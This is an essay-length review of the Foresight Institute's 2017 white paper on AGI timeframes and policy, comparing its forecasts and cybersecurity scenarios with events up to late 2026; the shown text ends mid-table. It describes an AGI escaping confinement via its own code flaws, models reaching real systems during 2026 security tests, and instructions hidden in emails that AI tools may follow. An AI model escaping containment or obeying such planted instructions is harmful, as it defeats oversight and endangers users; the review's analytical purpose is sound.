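# Foresight Institute's 2017 White Paper "Artificial General Intelligence: Timeframes &amp; Policy"

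## What was the 2017 workshop, and what kind of report came out of it?

*Artificial General Intelligence: Timeframes & Policy* (2017), by Allison Duettmann, is a 25-page white paper on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive and what that implies for policy. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Duettmann wrote the paper for the Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that Christine Peterson, Eric Drexler and James Bennett founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology. The institute later took up AI and computer security, and Duettmann is now its chief executive.

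The paper summarises a workshop that Foresight held in San Francisco on 10 August 2017, with 22 participants. It came out that November with "Timeframes" in the title on the cover and "Timelines" in the suggested citation inside. Kumar (2017) also noted in *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter* that two Future of Life Institute staff members had gone to a Foresight workshop on AGI timelines that August. Both also attended EA Global, the effective altruism community's annual conference, which met in San Francisco the same month and drew speakers from several of the same organisations. The conference probably made it easier to attract participants to the workshop.

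### Why Foresight held it

The motive, according to Duettmann, was that some researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner, which made work on policy look more urgent. Duettmann does not name these researchers, but senior staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, had reported a similar change of mind earlier that year. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, they explained why they now thought shorter timelines were more likely than they used to. (A timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, ideally with probabilities spread over many dates.)

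Part of the case was that AI research had become visibly exciting and well funded, so more talent would probably move into it, and that groups associated with AGI were showing signs of profit. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory all had AGI as a stated goal, and researchers had become more willing to discuss it. The technical part of the case was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Within a few months it had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest. MIRI's staff stressed that this improvement came from scaling up existing methods, without a large conceptual advance. They inferred that reaching human performance in other fields might take fewer breakthroughs than they had assumed.

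MIRI's researchers disagreed among themselves, and their pooled estimate still gave medium-to-high probability to a world without AGI in 2035. But they thought an earlier arrival moderately more likely than they had a year or two before, though they published no figure. In response, MIRI kept its new exploratory research private until at least late 2017, partly to avoid bringing AGI closer. It also put more effort into its relations with existing laboratories, reasoning that a short timeline leaves little room for newcomers.

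Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term future, showed weaker signs of the same mood. In its first-quarter report, the institute (2017) mentioned that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had started work on the options open to AI safety researchers if AGI came soon. According to its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017), Owen Cotton-Barratt then led a workshop on quick responses to a hypothetical surge in AI capabilities, well above the median expectation. Only the MIRI document records a changed estimate. The Oxford work was contingency planning, which people can do without thinking early AGI is likely.

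### Who took part

Duettmann lists the participants with their affiliations:

| Affiliation | Participants |
| --- | --- |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Niel Bowerman, Miles Brundage, Carrick Flynn, Andrew Snyder-Beattie |
| Foresight Institute (the host) | Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller, Christine Peterson |
| Google Brain, an AI research group at Google | Tom Brown, Melody Guan |
| Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology | Anthony Aguirre, Richard Mallah |
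| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Shahar Avin, Haydn Belfield |
| AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts | Katja Grace, John Salvatier |
| OpenAI | Durk Kingma |
| MIRI | Malo Bourgon |
| Center for Human Compatible AI, Berkeley | Mark Nitzberg |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group | Peter Eckersley |
| Internet Archive, a digital library | Brewster Kahle |
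| University of California, Berkeley | Tom Kalil |
| Formerly US Department of Health and Human Services | Jim O'Neill |

Only three of the 22 participants worked at laboratories building AI systems, and no one from DeepMind attended. Twelve came from six groups focused mainly on AI risk, AI forecasting or global catastrophes. No participant is listed with a current government post or a Chinese institution, although the last of Duettmann's three risk scenarios is largely about cooperation between the United States and China.

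This matters quite a lot for the forecasts, because people who take jobs at AI-risk organisations are probably readier, on average, than other AI researchers to believe that AGI could arrive within their careers. One would therefore expect a group of them to give early dates. In a 2016 review that Duettmann cites, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that most surveys on human-level AI had one of three faults: the respondents were mostly not AI scientists, they were mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, or they had not been chosen by an objective rule. One survey had asked the people who attended a particular conference. The Foresight list would not have met the review's standard either. A better sample was available, and two of the people who had gathered it attended the workshop. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had just surveyed a large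 number of machine learning researchers about AI progress.

The 22 participants' opinions were also not fully independent. Grace and Salvatier had the same employer and had worked on the same survey. Belfield and Snyder-Beattie had just co-written a report on existential risk and diplomacy, and Salvatier had published that year with Owain Evans, a colleague of the Oxford participants. People who read each other's drafts tend to make the same mistakes. This does little to weaken the policy half of the paper, since specialists are the obvious people to ask about what could go wrong. But the timeline estimates reflect the views of one intellectual circle in the summer of 2017 and shouldn't be read as the view of the field.

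### What they meant by AGI

The meeting initially defined AGI as Bostrom defines superintelligence: an intellect that far outperforms people in almost every field of thought. Some participants objected that AGI is different from superintelligence and less definite.

They had a point, since other writers define AGI much less strictly. Everitt, Lea and Hutter, in a review of research on AGI safety, require only that a system equal or exceed human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, counts any AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, with no comparison to people. A program that could do most office work about as well as a competent professional would be an AGI under Everitt and colleagues' definition but would fall well short of Bostrom's superintelligence. A much weaker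 program might already meet Baum's definition. A forecaster could therefore give three different dates, perhaps decades apart, without changing their view of how the technology would develop.

Other participants questioned what should count as an intellect. Duettmann cites *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written with Peterson and Miller, for the view that the superintelligence that matters is civilisation as a whole, people and machines together. Kahle had argued in a 2014 blog post that corporations are already a first generation of AI. All four were at the workshop. If they are right, superintelligence or AI of a sort is already here, which is one reason why the estimates ranged from zero to 80 years. Duettmann also questions the human yardstick, since human intelligence may not be all that general, given the limits of the brain and the biases that evolution left in it.

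The range of estimates therefore reflects disagreement about both the technology and what counts as AGI. Duettmann explains what the zero stood for, but readers otherwise cannot separate the two. Two years later, Colleen McKenzie wrote that disputes over the definition confound predictions of AGI, in her summary of a session on timelines for *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues. The problem persists, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists "define the target" as its first aim. It treats the demonstration of a capability, its deployment and the resulting change in society as events that may happen at different times.

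### What kind of evidence the paper is

The white paper is a summary by one author, Duettmann, who worked for the host. Duettmann mostly writes of "some participants" without indicating who or how many, so a given sentence may report a view nearly everyone held or one person's suggestion. The paper includes no individual forecasts and no vote on any policy. Duettmann says openly that the meeting was meant to start a dialogue, not to reach consensus on specific topics. To its credit, the paper records disagreements, such as whether AGI development is safer with one clear leader or with several competitors, and gives arguments on each side.

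It is harder to tell what the workshop itself contributed. The chapter on cybersecurity cites the paper by Peterson and colleagues five times in about three pages. According to the Foresight Institute, its three authors, all from Foresight, had presented that paper at a colloquium in Los Angeles in March 2017, more than four months before the workshop. The argument that AGI cannot be safe on insecure computers may well have persuaded the participants, but the host already held that position. Similarly, the recommendation that governments give more money to AI safety organisations came out of a meeting where many participants worked for one. The claims may still be right, but they are best read as the testimony of informed people with a stake in the matter.

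Duettmann thought it more instructive to study what could go wrong than to refine the dates, so the "Timeframes" of the title take up only about a fifth of the paper. After a page of definitions, five pages cover timelines, and much of that discussion is about why such estimates deserve distrust. The next nine pages cover the three risk scenarios, which concern insecure software, the near-term uses of narrow AI (systems trained for one task or a few), and cooperation among the powers that might build AGI. The last three pages before the references contain the conclusions, some general advice to governments, and a list of topics for later meetings.

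Few people outside the workshop's circle seem to have noticed the paper. MIRI's January 2018 newsletter mentioned it in part of one line in a list of links, next to Baum's survey, and the Future of Life Institute reposted the newsletter as *MIRI's January 2018 Newsletter* (2018). Both organisations had sent people to the workshop. The Future of Humanity Institute had sent four, but its update for the third quarter of 2017 described what each of them had been doing without mentioning the workshop. A web search found no review or scholarly citation of the paper, though one may exist, and nobody appears to have checked its expectations against later events. Any such check has to start from Duettmann's text and dated evidence of what happened afterwards.

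### The meetings of 2018 and 2019

Most participants wanted such meetings more regularly. They rated coordination, cybersecurity and the ways AGI might take off as the most useful topics for the next ones. Further discussion of when AGI might arrive was not among their top choices. In a survey, 72% of respondents chose coordination on the path to AGI, especially among the great powers, as the theme for 2018. This figure comes from the report on the 2018 meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, which does not give the number of respondents.

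The 2018 meeting had 51 listed participants, up from 22 in 2017. Twelve of the original 22 returned, but not the forecasting specialists Grace and Salvatier. DeepMind took part for the first time, and one participant came from a university in Hong Kong. The 2018 report had ten authors, who warned that their "generally Western backgrounds" limited their objectivity. For example, they said that defining "good AI" as AI that complies with human rights may already be a Western choice, and one that Chinese officials would be unlikely to share.

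Foresight held the third meeting on 20 June 2019 to discuss how to get rivals to cooperate in practice. The 53 people listed included one from Tsinghua University in Beijing and two from Hong Kong. Discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Even so, the 2019 report is easier to assess than the 2017 one, because most of its session summaries name the person who chaired the session or wrote it up. Timelines came up again in a single session, which ended with a call for policies that would work across the widest possible range of outcomes. The Foresight Institute's *Published Report of 2019 AGI Strategy Meeting Apply for 2020 Meeting* (2019) opened a small number of places to applicants for the first time, at a fourth meeting planned for 20 March 2020.

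## When did the participants expect AGI, and how do their estimates compare with events?

The participants' estimates ran from 0 to 80 years, or from 2017 to 2097. Duettmann saw a trend towards shorter timeframes. The participants gave considerable weight to AGI taking more than 25 years (after August 2042), but many also put significant probability on it taking less. They saw a "non-negligible" chance of AGI in 5 to 10 years, between August 2022 and August 2027. They thought a likely route was a seed AGI, a simple system that improves itself by rewriting its own code. Because a seed could start out primitive, it might come in 10 to 25 years, between 2027 and 2042.

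An answer of "0 years" could mean either that civilisation already counts as a superintelligence or that some primitive, unambitious AGI already existed. No program in 2017 came close to meeting Bostrom's definition, and Duettmann doesn't say which system anyone had in mind. Apart from the zeros, the earliest estimate in the paper is five years.

Duettmann attaches no percentages to "considerable", "significant" or "non-negligible". Someone who meant 5% and someone who meant 20% could both have accepted "non-negligible", so comparing the estimates with events is only a loose test of them.

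### Why the group distrusted its own numbers

The white paper gives more space to doubts about such estimates than to the estimates themselves. According to Duettmann, people are poor at judging novel events because they reason from simplified facts about how the world works. The availability bias (judging by whatever comes easily to mind) might lead them to underestimate the speed of AI progress, while the planning fallacy (expecting a project to take less time than it will) might lead them to overestimate it. Readers who know that forecasters are biased therefore still don't know which way to correct the estimates. Experts have these biases too, so a survey of experts can look more authoritative than it is.

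Another worry was that people count one person's view several times. If ten people at a workshop all took the date 2040 from the same colleague, their ten estimates would provide only as much evidence as one. This was a real danger in such a close-knit group.

The group's last objection was that giving a fixed date could encourage fatalism. When AGI arrives depends partly on what researchers, companies and governments decide to do, but people who hear a fixed date may conclude that nothing they do matters.

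Duettmann lists some remedies, such as training in forecasting, seeking out minority views, and joining public forecasting sites like Metaculus, which Anthony Aguirre, one of the participants, had co-founded. Forecasters learn little from such sites about predicting events decades away, because the feedback comes too late. Duettmann therefore suggested forecasting earlier events that would make AGI more likely. This was good advice, because without such forecasts no one could now say much about which AI forecasters have done well.

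### What the participants' models implied

Explicit models, which were meant to improve on intuition, also gave very different dates. One argument for an early arrival was that only one of the many approaches to AGI has to work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five independent approaches each have a 10% chance of succeeding by 2042. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five instead depend on the same missing idea, the chance stays close to 10%.

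One argument for a later arrival of AGI was that human intelligence may depend on inborn structure, like the structure that lets a giraffe walk shortly after birth. If so, programmers would have to reproduce it, which could take a long time. Estimates also depended on whether better software would be enough or AGI would need new kinds of hardware, such as optical computers.

Duettmann then compares AGI to three other scientific problems. Quantum gravity is an old problem that mainly needs an insight, so it could take many more decades or be solved suddenly. Scientists understand enough about building a living cell from scratch to know that it is many decades away. Quantum computers are very difficult to build, but engineers could plausibly succeed within several decades by refining what they already have. Many researchers had thought AI combined the difficulties of quantum gravity and the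 cell, but they were starting to think it more likely than before that AI resembled quantum computing.

That picture has held up best. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisits a March 2025 article that named four drivers of progress: pretraining (initial training on large amounts of data), reinforcement learning, extra computation when answering, and software that lets models act as agents. All four were still working in October 2026. They are mostly refinements of known techniques, though the workshop's analogy implied that such refinements could take several decades to produce results.

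### How the 2017 survey compares

The best outside comparison at the time was the survey by Grace and colleagues. They contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". On average, respondents gave this a 10% chance within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 (by 2061).

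The survey's results also gave the workshop participants good reason for their distrust. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a logically similar question, about when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Those forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2138, 122 years after the survey. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Answers also depended on whether the question fixed a probability and asked for the year or fixed a year and asked for the probability.

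The Foresight participants do not seem to have expected AGI much earlier than these researchers. The researchers' 10% chance by 2025 is at least as bold as the participants' "non-negligible" chance between 2022 and 2027. The survey's average for 2042 must be between 10% and 50%, which many people would call "significant". The participants may have expected AGI earlier, but Duettmann's wording is too vague to tell.

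In later rounds of the survey, the 50% date was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It had barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, just after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers' 50% date for the automation of every occupation was still 2116.

### The forecasts of 2026

Newer forecasts differ by about twenty years, partly because they concern different events. The main ones are the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the running forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and an estimate from the AI Futures Project by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. (Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record of prediction.)

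| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | Early December 2026 | Someone announces a single system that passes a set of tests | April 2030 |
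| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The Forecasting Research Institute has the most exact definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

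The headline year of 2050 is the median date if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave only an 80% chance that they would. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different answers. The survey also closed in May, before that autumn's striking results in mathematics.

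At the other extreme, Lifland and colleagues expect AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to all its human researchers, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Their main reason was that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They admit that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. I think the exact year matters less than how much a single report changed the views of people who study the question full time.

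The median forecast on Metaculus was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 that October, and April 2030 again by early December 2026. Individual forecasters followed a similar course, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026). They moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, mostly to later ones in 2025, and to earlier ones again in 2026. People may have been responding sensibly to the same news. But Metaculus also lists the post by Lifland and colleagues among the key factors for its question, so some users have probably adjusted their forecasts to match someone else's, which is the double-counting that workshop participants worried about.

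### Who has been right so far?

Todd scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated how fast AI would advance. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, while experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most people's, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, roughly 28 years before that date, OpenAI published a computer-checked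 solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one. An AI that could do nearly all office work better than professionals should affect the economy fairly soon, so these forecasts are relevant to AGI. Someone who underestimated progress on benchmarks may still be right about AGI, although repeatedly underestimating progress is a reason to expect AGI sooner.

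### Has AGI already arrived?

Some prominent people say AGI has arrived. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that it had on 8 September 2026, after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, this was Huang's second such declaration of the year, and in the first he had cited the popularity of AI agents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

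The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test, and adds that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Huang by citing ten varied tasks that Marcus had drawn up with Miles Brundage, another of the 2017 participants. The two would treat success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality.

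Whether AGI has arrived within the timeframes predicted at the workshop depends on the definition of AGI. This section uses Bostrom's superintelligence as the strict definition and Baum's AI that reasons across many domains as the weaker one.

| Window from August 2017 | Dates | Strict definition | Weaker definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 years | 2017 | True only if civilisation counts | Doubtful |
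| 5 to 10 years | August 2022 to August 2027 | Not met, with eight months left | Met by general-purpose language models |
| 10 to 25 years (seed AGI) | August 2027 to August 2042 | Not yet open | Too late |
| Over 25 years | After August 2042 | Not yet open | Too late |

Even Lifland and colleagues expect AGI, strictly defined, to arrive in the future. By the weaker definition, it arrived within ten years, and participants who gave most of their probability to later dates expected it too late.

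The tests on Metaculus fall between these definitions. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the user Anthony (2020) asked about a system that can do various things a typical college graduate finds easy. Examples in The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* include exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and solving the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from a picture. One system must have all the skills. The median forecast was 2050 in early 2020, but by 2023 it was January 2026. In late October 2026 the question was still open, with a median of 3 September 2027, less than a month after the workshop's 5-to-10-year window closes.

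The harder Metaculus question, which has a median of 2030, requires a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria, including this test. A single system has to meet all of them, which also matters for the claims about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI credits its Navier–Stokes proof to a more capable internal model, as the AGI Society notes, and used Astra afterwards to formalise and verify it, so the discovery doesn't count as Astra's.

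If August 2027 passes without AGI in the strict sense, that will be very weak evidence about the workshop's judgement. A hypothetical participant might have given AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, 40% at 10 to 25 years and 50% later. After ten years without AGI, the participant would drop the 10% and scale up the rest to about 44% (40/90) and 56% (50/90), which hardly changes the forecast. A sceptic who gave the first ten years only 1% would have put the chance of no AGI in that period at 99%, compared with the participant's 90%, so the absence of AGI would favour the sceptic by a factor of just 1.1. An arrival before August 2027 would favour the participant by a factor of ten.

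### Was language a poor guide to AGI?

Duettmann wrote in the white paper that progress in single domains, such as processing human language, is not a good indicator of progress towards AGI, a claim that is easier to check. A seed AGI might at first be worse than specialised programs in each domain and then learn fast, so anyone watching the specialised programs' scores would miss its progress.

The example was unlucky, because the most general AI systems of the following years grew out of language modelling. Two months before the workshop, researchers at Google had introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and demonstrated it on translation. Tom Brown, who attended the workshop from Google Brain, was later first author of the 2020 paper on GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a few examples. Someone who followed language research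 closely from 2017 would have been better able to anticipate these systems than someone who ignored it and waited for a seed AGI.

ARC-AGI-3 provides another check, because it is the kind of general milestone that the participants wanted. The test uses no language, even for instructions. An AI has to explore unfamiliar environments, work out the goal and plan its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that, when the test launched that month, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra, a model descended from language models, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to the AGI Society.

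Duettmann was better justified in citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. General milestones can become targets as easily as narrow ones. ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in six months, and ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench.

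The white paper also cited *AI Progress Measurement*, a project that Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser had started at the Electronic Frontier Foundation in 2017. According to Duettmann, the project sorted AI problems into those already solved, those solvable within five years and those that would stay hard for longer, and none looked too hard in principle. Duettmann warned that such a list might underestimate the speed of progress because it ignores possible breakthroughs, and most forecasters did go on to underestimate it. Eckersley left the foundation in 2018 and died in 2022. By 2026 the best-known measurements came from specialist groups such as METR, Epoch AI and ARC Prize. The white paper also suggested measuring how much AI shortens the time to the next scientific breakthrough, and METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress is a similar measure.

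## What did the report say about cybersecurity and near-term AI, and what followed?

The first of the white paper's three risk scenarios concerned insecure software, which was already a danger in 2017, whatever the timeline for AGI. Duettmann argued that even an AGI with exactly the goals its designers intended could be unreliable, because it would run on computers that people know how to break into. Hackers might sabotage or reprogram it. A small bug might distort how it carried out its goals. Such distortions are usually a minor problem in narrow AI but could be catastrophic in a system with much greater reach. The AGI might also find flaws in its own code and use them to alter itself or escape from a computer meant to confine it.

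Duettmann also predicted that AI would learn to find new zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the people who could fix them) instead of just exploiting those that hackers had already found. The larger fear was that cyber risk could grow dramatically if attackers' methods improved along with AI while defence fell behind.

### Has AI favoured attackers?

AI now finds enormous numbers of new vulnerabilities. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious ones in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April (Emberson, 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*). But these figures mostly reflect the work of defenders, since attackers don't usually report what they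 find.

Attackers have gained more from known flaws than from new ones. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. The researchers attributed the rise to faster use of known, high-risk flaws, not to "a flood of new zero-days". Attackers can use AI to compare a program before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed, and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Duettmann had cited the security company Symantec's finding that a new zero-day appeared about once a week in 2015, twice the rate of the year before. If that rate had kept doubling every year, there would have been over 100,000 new zero-days in 2026.

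For most of 2026, officials saw no rise in attacks to match the rise in disclosures. In September Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that AI would favour attackers for the time being because defenders could not yet use it as freely. On 3 November the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the centre reported that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the weaknesses involved were not new and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

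The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), issued on 5 December, described "largely automated cyberattacks" on organisations around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) that an executive order tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

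The NCSC's reassurance about good practice applies to the attacks of that autumn, but the strongest models can already do more. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes tests on a simulated company network that the institute built to be hard to attack. A security firm helped design the network, the NCSC reviewed the design, and nobody planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April the best model had only just managed a small, weakly defended network.

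The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Criminals using public versions would find the attack harder. But Zero Energy followed many of the practices that the NCSC recommends, and these were not enough to protect it. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published with the results, warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

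Events have also borne out part of the argument about AGI itself. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. This resembles Duettmann's scenario of a confined AGI breaking out, although these models were not AGI in the strict sense and were taking part in hacking tests.

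Hackers can also take control of an AI in a way that the white paper did not anticipate. The FBI warns that they can hide instructions in an email or invoice, and that an AI tool that reads it may follow them. This can happen even when the underlying software works perfectly, so a secure computer is necessary for a reliable AGI but contributes less to its reliability than Duettmann's argument implies.

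### What became of the proposed defences?

Duettmann listed the defences as possibilities and did not predict that anyone would adopt them. The only forecast was that society would probably not rebuild its software from scratch, and it hasn't. Companies have instead issued patches at record rates. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos had found, and that rushed patches may have caused outages at Microsoft, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration.

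Duettmann wanted contests that reward defence, unlike DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, which tended to encourage work on attack. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later held almost exactly the kind of contest the white paper suggested. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, patched 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws. This is the proposal with the clearest success, though nothing suggests that the white paper inspired the contest.

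The paper also suggested rewarding hackers who work for attackers if they disclose flaws instead. By 2026 there were too few people to fix flaws, so paying for more reports would help less than it would have in 2017.

Duettmann proposed that the National Security Agency, which collects software flaws for use in spying, privately tell vendors and customers about every flaw that affected them, then publish any that remained after a set date. On 15 November 2017, the same month as the white paper, the White House published a charter for its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The charter favours disclosure, but it lets the government keep flaws secret and sets no date for making them public. The government later reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year.

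The deadline would be riskier now because attackers can exploit a published flaw quickly. Even in 2017, a warning did not protect everyone. Microsoft patched a flaw that March that the NSA had known about, and two months later the WannaCry worm spread through computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

**Formally verified software.** Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification. The white paper's example was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), which had also survived a full-scale mock attack. It is now used in defence and in some cars, but most computers still run on much larger systems without such a proof. Linux is one of these, and according to Horne, its kernel received patches for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month of 2026.

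One reason is the amount of work involved. The original proof for seL4 took roughly 20 person-years for under 10,000 lines of code. AI may reduce that work, since it can now write computer-checked proofs in mathematics. The white paper had suggested research on automated proofs. But someone must still specify what the software should do, and a proof's guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. In January 2018, researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that let one program read another's secrets. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor behaves as specified, so it gave no guarantee against them.

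Another old technique Duettmann recommended, capability-based security, has held up better. It gives each program only the permissions its task requires. The FBI now similarly recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, as well as a human check before any AI tool that reads outside material can make a payment.

Drawing on Peterson and colleagues, Duettmann argued that companies with poor security survive because their environment is not hostile enough. The Bitcoin and Ethereum blockchains were supposedly different because anyone could attack them and losses were final, so weak systems would fail early. In this view, secure systems of this kind might eventually replace the rest of the world's software.

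The white paper's example, the 2016 theft from an Ethereum investment fund called The DAO, fits this argument poorly, because most of Ethereum's users agreed to alter the blockchain's record so that investors could recover their money. Some later thieves exploited flaws in contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain. In 2022, for example, a thief forged an approval at the Wormhole bridge and took over $300 million. Others targeted the wallets and companies that hold people's keys. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after tampering with the wallet software its staff used to approve transfers.

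The argument is somewhat persuasive for the core protocols of Bitcoin and Ethereum, which have suffered no comparable theft, but it fails for the businesses and contracts built on them. Bybit borrowed money to cover its losses and kept trading, which an insecure company in a hostile environment should be unable to do if the theory is right.

### Could insecurity prevent a worse war?

Some workshop participants saw a benefit in leaving computers vulnerable. A country or company that led in AI could slow its closest rival by hacking it instead of bombing it, and the delay could give the leader more time to work on safety. Other participants replied that such an attack might destabilise relations between the powers, and the group reached no consensus.

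Hacking has delayed an adversary before. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010. Yet both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, so the cyberattack at best postponed the use of force. In February 2022, Russia hacked the Viasat satellite network as part of the opening attack in its invasion of Ukraine.

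The objection also assumes that the leader in AI would be the one to benefit from weak security. When an attack on a hardened network costs a few hundred dollars in computing, the runner-up can afford it too, as can criminals with no interest in AI safety. That seems a serious risk to accept in order to keep one alternative to war open.

### The five near-term concerns

The second scenario covers harms from narrow AI. Duettmann moves easily between what AI "will" do and what it "could" do, and the difference matters for judging the white paper:

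| Concern | What Duettmann expected | What Duettmann raised as possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | Smaller, cheaper and more widespread weapons | Terrorist drones that recognise faces; attacks that frame another country |
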